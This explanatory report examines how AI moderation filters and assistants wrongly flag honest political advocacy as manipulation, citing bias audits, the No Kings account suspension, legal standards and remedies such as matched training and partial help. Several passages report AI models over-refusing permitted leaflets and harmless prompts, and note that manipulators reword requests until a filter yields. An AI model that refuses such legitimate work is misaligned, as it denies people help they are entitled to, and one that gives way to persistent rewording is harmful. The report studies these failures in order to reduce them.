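On the longer texts, Claude wrongly flagged about 25 percent of those about men, compared with 8 percent overall. Violence was the most common theme in the mistakes on this material, so action films may be part of the reason. (On the short texts, Claude's published ratio and its overall error rate of 60 percent can't both be right, because together they imply that it wrongly flagged more than 100 percent of the texts about white people.)

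The results support some minority complaints more than others. Every service made more mistakes, or gave scores that were too high, on texts about non-Christian religions. On the short texts, the services generally did worse on minority groups than on the corresponding majority, except on race. Only texts about Christian and straight people mostly avoided these problems, although Google's and OpenAI's services also scored texts about Christians too high.

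These differences could arise because harmless texts about some groups are harder to judge than those about others. A collection of short artificial phrases allows a stricter test, similar to a paired-prompt test, because only the word for the group changes. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.6 times its average rate and phrases with terms for straight people at 1.8 times. It almost never flagged the versions for other groups, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar phrases. Claude wrongly flagged phrases about white people at about five times its average rate and phrases about non-white people at slightly below that average.

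On this evidence, LGBT users have good reason to complain about OpenAI's filter, and white users about Claude as a moderator. However, the ratios are based on what a text is about, not who wrote it or which party the writer supports.

Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 of each service's mistakes on the short texts. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's, 26 of Llama Guard's and 25 of Google's, but only six of those from Perspective, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. People often discuss politics in comment sections, so these counts don't prove that the services are more likely to misjudge political texts. The researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology and did not sort the texts by side. Sorting them, and also counting the harmless political comments that the services left alone, would make it possible to measure viewpoint skew directly.

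Human reviewers may not correct such errors. On a neighbourhood social network, five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and other users disproportionately reported the same kind of post. If a company trains its next classifier on those reports, the classifier may repeat the mistake.

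## What do the mistakes cost people who want to speak?

A wrongful removal or refusal can stop a speaker's message or delay it until it no longer matters. It can also make people more cautious about what they say next, and it keeps others from reading something they might have wanted to. Hardly any research measures these harms for people wrongly flagged as manipulators. Most of the evidence concerns accounts suspended for unusual activity, posts scored for toxicity, or moderation in general.

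### The lost message

When an AI assistant refuses a request, it often does the user little harm, because the user can write the text without help or try another assistant. In the Oversight Board's audit, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and limericks.

A 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gives a rough idea of what people still lose when an assistant refuses to help. They gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their texts about 18 percent higher. A competent writer whom an assistant refuses might therefore lose ten minutes on a half-hour task. Weaker writers gained the most in quality, so they would lose more from a refusal. The tasks weren't political. A tenant who needs a leaflet in a language they can't write would lose far more than ten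 minutes.

Platform removals are harder to work around. The residents can rewrite a petition in an evening, but they can't take their Facebook followers with them to another site.

### The lost moment

A call to protest is worth little the day after the protest. In three cases, the dates show how much time the organisers lost.

| Case | What went offline | Planned action | Back online |
|---|---|---|---|
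| Counter-protest in Washington | Event page, 31 July 2018 | 10–12 August | No, organisers made a new page |
| Wet'suwet'en support rally | More than 200 accounts, 19 September 2020 | 21 September, moved to 28 September | Evening of 21 September |
| No Kings protests | Instagram account, 17 October 2026, about 1:30 p.m. | Same day | About 3 p.m., but no new posts until after 5 p.m. |

The No Kings coalition's main Instagram account vanished while the coalition was holding thousands of events against President Trump across the United States, as DeFrank (2026) reported that day in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*. According to Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, Meta apologised just after 6 p.m. and called the suspension an error. Meta said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger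 its automated systems, but the coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

Meta then gave a different explanation, saying its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) likewise reports that "reading" activity set off the system. Both explanations describe a filter that reacts to a sudden rise in activity, not to what the coalition said. Organisers are likely to be busiest on the day of a protest, so such a filter is most likely to make mistakes when they do the most harm.

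The suspension probably had little effect on turnout at the protests, since many were already under way. The coalition could not post to its followers for at least three and a half hours on a day meant to encourage early voting before the midterm elections. Nobody has measured how many votes or protesters were lost as a result.

The anti-pipeline groups in British Columbia escaped a worse loss by luck. National Observer reports that Facebook didn't restore their accounts until the night of their online rally's original date, but they had decided the week before to postpone the rally. Their Facebook event still showed the old date, and the suspended administrators couldn't use their accounts to correct it.

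The Washington organisers had ten days to recover, and they had been planning offline since June. HuffPost reported that more than 1,500 people were attending or interested on their new event page, compared with about 3,200 on the page Facebook had disabled. More may have joined later. Facebook offered to help promote the new page, but several activists thought an email from the company about the removal looked like spam or phishing. Of the three cases, only this one involved a platform label close to "manipulation".

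### What a social network is worth to a protest

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) estimates how much VK, Russia's most popular social network, contributed to protests against election fraud in December 2011. Simply comparing cities with many and few VK users could mislead, because those cities may differ in other ways that affect protest.

The researchers instead used an accident of VK's history. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 and first invited students at his own university in St Petersburg, which made friends and relatives in their home towns more likely to join. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in the same years as Durov therefore had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students several years earlier or later made no such difference. Across 625 cities, they estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the chance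 of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that the original study used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct distances, the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use almost disappeared, and the estimates became too imprecise to use. The corrigendum attributes this to a technical problem: the two distances are almost perfectly correlated, so the method can't separate their effects.

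Their preferred correction, which uses driving distances, implies that 10 percent more users raised the chance of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points and 1 to 51 percent. The researchers chose this control after the old one failed, which calls for some caution, but they got similar results when they kept only one of the original distances.

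VK seems to have helped people coordinate rather than turning them against the government. Support for the government was higher where VK was more widespread. In larger cities, protest was also weaker where users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both networks.

The study measures the effect of having had a social network for years, in a country where the state controlled much of the traditional media, so it doesn't show how many people a single deleted post would have brought to the town hall. The effect also appeared only above a certain level of VK use, so losing one post might change nothing. But the result for divided networks suggests a problem with the advice to switch platforms. If half of the tenants' supporters move to Telegram and half stay on Facebook, each half will find it harder to see that the other is coming.

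### Silence afterwards

Self-censorship leaves no published post to count, so many studies ask people about it. A 2013 study by Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer instead recorded when 3.9 million Facebook users typed a post or comment and then did not publish it. Over 17 days, 71 percent of the users did this at least once. The data don't show why. Some may have feared a penalty, but others may not have wanted a relative to read the post.

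Researchers can ask people for their reasons in a survey, but they have to rely on what people say they will do. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues published a survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after moderators had removed one of each user's posts. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to say they would post again.

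Some people keep speaking but disguise their words. In a study published in 2023, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", coded language used to get past filters, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". The creators used it to avoid moderation they considered unjustified while keeping their videos findable for their audience. Nineteen interviews can't show how common the practice is, and creators may avoid words that no filter would have caught. Algospeak can also limit a campaign's reach, because newcomers may not understand it or know what to search for.

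The best evidence on what people do after a removal is more reassuring. In a 2023 study of 412 million Facebook comments, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West compared comments that scored just above and just below the threshold for automatic action. These comments are nearly alike, so any later difference in the commenters' behavior probably comes from the filter. Deletion reduced their later rule-breaking for longer than it reduced their commenting in general. Most of them seem to have kept commenting but changed how they wrote.

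That finding may not extend to honest advocates. The study didn't separate correct deletions from mistaken ones, and losing one comment is a much smaller penalty than losing an account. An organiser who writes more carefully after a mistaken deletion might drop the angry sentence that would have drawn people to a protest, and a count of comments wouldn't measure that loss.

What people say about protest can also differ from what they do. In the Russian study, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say they were ready to protest when asked weeks before the 2011 election, yet those cities had more protest after the vote.

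### Abuse and fake campaigns also silence people

Moderation can bring people into a conversation as well as drive them out. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults, 27 percent said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed. That figure is also self-reported, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. In a study of 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science forum, published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias displayed the community's rules at the top of some discussions. This increased newcomers' participation by 70 percent on average. Displaying rules is much milder than deleting posts, so the experiment doesn't show that more deletion would have the same effect.

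Fake campaigns can drown out real people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Many used real people's names without their consent. People who submitted honest comments had little chance of standing out.

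These are good reasons to have filters, but a mistaken removal is still just as harmful, since deleting an honest petition protects nobody from abuse. The reasons matter when setting the threshold for removal, because raising it to spare more advocates also leaves up more of the posts that frighten others away.

### Debate that others never see

Readers also lose something when a filter removes posts, even if every removal follows the rule. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) measured this loss in 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US users. The study used Perspective's toxicity scores, so it doesn't measure wrongful flags for manipulation.

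The researchers first used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers. Tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the whole collection forms a cloud of points in which tweets about the same thing lie close together. The researchers then removed the toxic tweets and measured how much the cloud had changed, using a standard measure called the Bhattacharyya distance:

Distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ]

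Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the cloud before and after the removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe its spread before and after, and Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second when the spread changes. For example, if a one-dimensional cloud kept its centre but its variance fell from 4 to 1, the first term would be zero and the second about 0.11.

Counting topics would be simpler but could miss a lot. If one political side wrote half the tweets on every topic and a filter deleted all of that side's tweets, each topic's share of the debate would stay the same.

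Removing tweets at random hardly changed the cloud. Removing those with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3 percent of the total, changed it roughly as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which removes about 6 percent of the tweets. The toxicity filter therefore caused more distortion per tweet. About 96 percent of the change came from a reduction in the cloud's spread. The filter had mostly removed tweets unlike the rest, leaving a narrower debate.

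Tweets insulting political figures were the most affected, followed by tweets about racism and Trump. Black Lives Matter, the police and protests were also among the 20 most affected topics.

Deleting toxic tweets removed subjects and opinions from the debate along with the swearing. Habibi and colleagues tested whether the loss of rude words alone could explain the distortion. They had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets politely, and replacing the tweets with these versions distorted the debate less than deleting them. They also mathematically removed the toxicity dimension from the numbers, and deletion still caused a substantial, though somewhat smaller, distortion.

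The measure treats all content as equally worth keeping, so losing a racist rant counts the same as losing an angry complaint about the police. It also leaves out how people react, including those who might speak up once the abuse is gone. And it doesn't measure mistakes, since even a perfect toxicity classifier would distort the debate if people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. A filter that treated urgency as manipulation might reduce calls to act in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

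### What human rights law asks

Two articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, protect most of what advocates do. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, so the readers of a deleted petition have a claim as well as its writers. Article 21 protects peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained in 2020 that Article 21 also covers online assemblies and publicizing a coming protest.

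Governments may restrict both rights only if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary for a listed aim, such as public order or the rights of others. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it can achieve its aim, is the least intrusive measure that would work, and does no more harm than the aim justifies.

Under these tests, protecting users' data from automated collection is a reasonable aim for the No Kings suspension. But if Meta could have blocked the tool and left the account online, suspending the account was not the least intrusive measure. The timing also affects whether the suspension was proportionate, because 90 minutes offline harmed the coalition more on the day of the protests than it would have a week later.

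The covenant binds states, while companies come under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, every company should avoid infringing people's rights, look for risks in advance and help put right any harm it causes. No court enforces the principles directly, though Meta has committed itself to them. A company that removes millions of items a day can't judge whether each removal is proportionate, but it can consider proportionality when it writes a rule or sets a threshold.

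### Why the First Amendment doesn't help

The First Amendment restrains governments but not private companies, though many Americans call a wrongful removal a violation of it. The residents could sue the town council for banning their petition, but they would have no First Amendment claim against Facebook for removing it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, so a law forcing Facebook to carry the petition might violate the company's own rights.

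In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf. It is less clear when a request becomes coercion. Legum reports that the Justice Department asked Meta in October 2025 to shut down a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", and that Meta complied.

AI companies face similar pressure. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, published by the US free-speech group FIRE, describes a letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. No lawsuit followed, but FIRE argues that such threats push developers to change their models' answers. The article doesn't show that OpenAI changed any answers. FIRE also wants courts to recognise AI output as protected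 speech, because officials could otherwise dictate answers openly.

### Collateral censorship

A government can also suppress lawful speech without asking anyone to remove it. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when the law threatens a company with penalties for other people's speech and the company blocks more than the law requires. The US Supreme Court recognised the problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court struck it down because sellers would stock only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to other lawful books.

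The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent, and the platform must pay 10,000 dollars if it leaves up a post that turns out to be illegal. It saves money by removing any post with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being illegal. Now suppose that the post is the tenants' call to the town hall, worth 50 dollars to them and their readers, and that an illegal post does 10,000 dollars' worth of harm. Removal would then be worthwhile for society only above a chance of one in 200. The platform removes everything between those two limits because it doesn't bear the tenants' loss. (All these amounts are invented.)

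Germany's 2017 law on social networks drew criticism because it threatened fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures to remove illegal posts but set no matching penalty for removing legal ones. China's rules for generative AI create a more severe version of this imbalance.

In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, which weakens the incentive to remove posts. The law may not cover text that a company's own model writes, and courts have not settled the question. An AI company could therefore face more legal risk for writing the tenants' flyer than Facebook does for hosting it, while it loses almost nothing by refusing one flyer.

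## Can the mistakes be cut without letting real manipulation through?

A company that loses almost nothing by refusing a flyer will tend to refuse more flyers than its users would like. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for deciding how cautious a filter should be, based on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a filter estimates that a post has probability p of being manipulative. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly blocking an honest post, and C2 the cost of missing a manipulative one. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C2. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

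(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

| Judgement about the costs | C1 | C2 | Block if p is above | A post with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Block |
| A wrongful block is four times worse | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | Leave up |
| A miss is nine times worse | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Block |

Someone who accepts the last row should block a petition even if it has an 85 percent chance of being honest.

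Companies and speakers disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake does because each group is hurt by a different kind. A missed influence operation can bring a platform bad headlines, angry advertisers and questions from parliament, while tenants bear nearly all of the loss when their petition is deleted. But a nurse accused of negligence by 40 invented patients would also have good reason to consider missed manipulation very harmful.

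The rule requires the actual probability that a post is manipulative, and a classifier's score often isn't that probability. If half the texts used to train the classifier were manipulative, a score of 0.8 could correspond to a probability of only about 2 percent on a platform where 0.5 percent of posts are manipulative.

When Meta became more cautious about removing posts in early 2025, its mistakes in the United States fell by half, by its own estimate, while the prevalence of most rule-breaking content barely changed. Meta had raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, given others additional signals and sometimes required several layers of review. The two exceptions were on Facebook, where the prevalence of bullying rose slightly and that of violent and graphic content rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta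 attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

The digital rights group SMEX calls the flat prevalence misleading because Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025 and now measures violations by the relaxed standard. The objection is serious, since a post that no longer breaks a rule is no longer counted, even if it is as harmful as before. Meta also gave no comparable figure for covert campaigns, so its results are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

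To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, a filter needs better information, or the company needs an option between blocking a post and leaving it alone.

### Tests that count both mistakes

A useful test has to include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused every political request would never help a manipulator. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes an April 2026 test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

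Whether this is good news for protesters depends on which legitimate requests were tested. Anthropic gives campaign content and civic engagement resources as examples, but doesn't mention angry leaflets or calls to protest, which are harder cases. Earlier Claude models refused many flyers in the Oversight Board's audit. A model could help with every voter guide and still refuse to write a leaflet that calls the mayor a coward. Even if the 300 requests were a random sample of legitimate ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1 percent.

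Anthropic also simulated influence operations, in which a user works step by step towards fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. These conversations imitate bad actors, so the test measures missed manipulation but not wrongful refusals. A fairer test would add honest organisers who ask for slogans, then posts, then a schedule, and would report how often the model refused them.

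Newer models seem to have improved both at avoiding these mistakes and at stopping real manipulation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new election test with longer conversations. Anthropic also reports very low rates of over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts related to its usage policy.

Sometimes the problem is the prompts that a test labels harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier safety test. It judged some of them borderline, including a candidate's request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, and found it unreasonable to treat answers to some of the questions as violations. A company that trained its model to do well on that test could teach it to refuse ordinary campaigners.

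*SpecEval* found that GPT-4.1 did worse on OpenAI's rule against political manipulation than on the company's rules overall, but this finding has a similar weakness. It tested each rule with 20 prompts chosen to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so the scores aren't failure rates in everyday use. The AI judges could also be too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice. A judge that reads the political rule in the same way might penalise a harmless letter to a councillor. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and its low score doesn't separate unwanted help from unwanted refusals.

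### Judging deception instead of tone

The most direct remedy is for filters to look for false claims and false identities instead of treating anger and urgency as evidence of manipulation. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested whether AI assistants can make this distinction. Under its definition, strong one-sided advocacy isn't manipulation if it is transparent and grounded in evidence.

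The researchers wrote ten scenarios about local disputes, over issues such as bike lanes and police cameras, and asked seven models for help. Another AI model scored each reply for manipulation from 1 to 5. When a user asked for a strong statement that acknowledged the other side's best concern, every model scored between 1.0 and 1.1, so the scoring model did not rate forceful advocacy as manipulative. When the user asked instead for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less space for opponents, scores rose by an average of 1.17 points.

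The researchers then added a short instruction for the models to distinguish advocacy from manipulation, preserve opposing concerns and redirect manipulative requests towards honest alternatives. Under the same pressure, GPT-5.4's manipulation score fell from 2.1 to 1.3, mostly without outright refusals. The open-weight models improved less.

This is encouraging, but ten invented disputes is a small sample, and the standard requires more than honesty. A judge could mark down the clinic leaflet for leaving out the council's side, although nobody expects a leaflet to include it. An assistant that followed the instruction closely might add the council's case to every flyer, and the residents would probably delete that part.

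The equivalent remedy for platforms is to require evidence of deception about identity, such as one device running many accounts, before acting against coordinated activity. Researchers outside the companies can't easily test how well this works, because they don't see which devices the accounts use.

### A written policy and more context

A language model can read the platform's policy along with the post, instead of learning a category from labelled examples. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and tested this approach on them. The labels covered nudity, threats, rudeness and similar categories, but not manipulation.

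Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, instead of only label names and short descriptions, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 25 percent. So the models' extra flags had been mostly mistakes, and spelling out the exceptions removed many of them.

On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemini caught 67 percent of the rule-breaking posts, but 45 percent of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's system caught only 12 percent but made no wrongful flags. Someone who thinks a wrongful block is four times worse than a miss might therefore prefer Bluesky's system, despite its lower F1 score. None of the models flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organisations, including news media and NGOs, but such organisations probably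 write more calmly than a tenants' group.

A filter can also make these mistakes because its written policy is too broad. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a classifier that looks for "political persuasion or manipulation". The instructions permit neutral guidance, such as telling people that they can contact their representatives, but count advocacy for a specific policy outcome as a violation. The clinic leaflet would violate this rule, so a classifier that applied the rule more accurately would flag the leaflet more consistently.

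*Case as Judge* (2026) reports that minor changes to a policy's wording or presentation can also alter the decision on an unchanged post. It proposes comparing each new post with past decisions instead, so that a company can change its policy by relabelling the old cases. This might help protesters if the collection contains enough honest protest material. If it consists mostly of old fake campaigns, the method would repeat the mistake that removed the hypothetical petition about the clinic.

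Context means information beyond the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example prompt that includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A moderator with that information could see that the author of a furious leaflet has written about the same town for years, but could not tell from it whether the council plans to close the clinic. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and people who can interpret a community's values.

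### Training on matched legitimate examples

A model trained mainly on requests it should refuse can learn to refuse anything that looks similar. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests for political persuasion. After training, it refused 85 percent of such requests, up from 9 percent, but it also refused 74 percent of a separate set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 2 percent.

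The remedy is to train the model on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, so that the subject no longer predicts the right answer. The researchers added about 5,000 legitimate counterparts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without matched examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
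| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer legitimate requests and missed 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the change avoids about seven wrongful refusals for each additional miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is at least about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should reject the change. But if nine in ten requests are legitimate, it avoids more than 60 wrongful refusals for each additional miss, and the same person should accept it.

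This trial is among the most relevant because it concerns political persuasion and counts both kinds of error, but its definition of harm is a problem. The researchers treat targeted persuasive rhetoric as something a model may need to refuse, and their examples of acceptable requests are factual questions, neutral summaries and non-persuasive explanations. The tenants' petition could easily be classed as harmful under that definition. The same method would be a better test for advocates if it classed honest leaflets as legitimate and fake testimonials as harmful.

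Research on other subjects supports using matched examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues in harmful training data that set off refusals, then wrote harmless requests containing the same cues. Using these requests gave a much better balance of safety and usefulness than using a general collection of harmless requests, even with far fewer examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained a model's internal representations to separate toxic requests from those that only seem toxic, and reports fewer needless refusals without making the model less safe.

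Fixes that reduce needless refusals without retraining the model seem to involve more of a trade-off. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three of them on four Llama models. All three made the models more willing to answer safe prompts, but also more willing to answer unsafe ones, particularly in the older models.

Developers can also train a model to treat political sides consistently. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), such training raised an even-handedness score from 82 to 98 percent and cut refusals from 4 percent to zero. Those measures can't show whether the model also became more likely to write deceptive material for both sides equally.

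### Partial help instead of refusal

An assistant can also answer the acceptable part of a request. If a tenants' group asks for a leaflet and 40 testimonials from invented neighbours, the assistant could write the leaflet, decline the testimonials and offer a form for collecting real ones.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond in roughly this way. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

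Reward = helpfulness × safety

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal gets little. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with this reward and one to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the second's. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the second's in 30 percent. The first model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

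The human reviewers judged prompts about illicit behaviour, such as crime, so the result may not carry over to protest. The reward also counts constructive alternatives as help, so a model might score well by deflecting, for example by offering a neutral summary to someone who asked for a leaflet.

The kind of partial help also matters. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that could serve good or bad purposes, in fields such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity. Vague, high-level answers were unsafe 58 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for direct answers and 19 percent when a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The models chose their own approach to each request, so some of the difference may come from the requests. But the result gives little support for answering sensitive questions with generalities,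 which is also the response that frustrates advocates most.

The same study found that in about a quarter of the sets of paraphrased requests, a model answered some versions safely and others unsafely. A determined manipulator can keep rewording a request until one version works, while an honest user may give up after the first refusal.

### Human review, appeals and notices

A company can send a post to a human reviewer instead of immediately blocking it or leaving it up. Suppose that a wrongful block carries a penalty of 4, a miss 1 and a review 0.2, and that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that a post is manipulation, review has a lower expected penalty than leaving the post up when p is above 0.2, and a lower one than blocking it when p is below 0.95. The company should therefore automatically block only posts above 0.95 and send those between 0.2 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

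Human reviewers make mistakes, and as the case of the Argentine poem showed, a second reviewer helps only if they see the whole post. Volume is also a problem, since the 244,000 flags in the earlier base-rate example would take about 8,100 hours to review at two minutes each. A company could reserve review for petitions, protest calls and other civic content, but it would need another classifier to find them. Meta has also used language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is highly confident that they break no rule, which leaves reviewers more time for difficult cases. It did not report how much the additional layers of review contributed to the fall in mistakes.

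An appeal starts only after content is blocked, so its usefulness to a protest depends on how quickly it is decided. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and platforms don't have to follow its decisions. Part of the delay comes from the platforms, which have 30 days to hand over the disputed content. The Centre also received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. People organizing a march for next Saturday need an answer within hours. Meta restored the No Kings account in about 90 minutes, but few local groups attract as much attention.

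Fast appeals also lower the threshold for blocking. If reliable correction within an hour reduced the harm of a wrongful block from 4 to 1, and the harm of a miss stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The platform could then catch more manipulation without treating advocates worse overall. A company that wants aggressive filters therefore has a good reason to pay for quick appeals.

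Clear notices help people correct a mistake, though they don't prevent it. A useful notice would identify the post, the rule and the deadline for an appeal. The vague notices sent to the Wet'suwet'en supporters gave them little idea of what to contest. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta has since made its notices more specific for posts it removes after formal government reports. For AI assistants, the company would have to take the reason it gives in a notice from the filter's records, because the model's own explanation is unreliable. There is little evidence on how far clearer notices reduce the number of mistakes that go uncorrected.

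### What if manipulators fake the context?

Critics of these remedies can point out that covert operators will supply whatever context makes the filter more lenient, such as writing petitions or inventing a local history for an account. Meta's recent cases show that operators already do this. They include a Russian network that used AI-generated content posing as grassroots news in sub-Saharan Africa, and an Iranian one with fake political scientists whose posts other accounts amplified. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also includes influence operations among the misuse of Claude.

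The best way to stop manipulators from exploiting an exemption for civic posts is to limit what it covers. A platform can stop counting anger, urgency and slogans against these posts while still checking every account for deception about identity. An operator who labels a fake campaign a petition then avoids only the tone filter, which was already poor at recognising fake campaigns. The platform should also give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Anyone can type "local tenant" into a profile, but it is harder to run 500 accounts for years without shared devices, payments or login patterns.

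AI assistants have less information to judge by, since they usually can't verify who is asking. But someone who lies to get a single leaflet gains little, because another model or a competent writer could produce it too. Hundreds of false personas are much more useful to a manipulation campaign, and a company can look for them across an account's requests without refusing the first request for a leaflet.

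Some manipulation would still get through. A patient operator with a few well-kept accounts could pass the identity checks, and so could real people who are paid to lie. Stricter proof of identity would catch more of them but also exclude dissidents who hide their names from the police. A platform could let dissidents prove to a third party that they are real without revealing their names publicly, but they would then have to trust that party with their safety.
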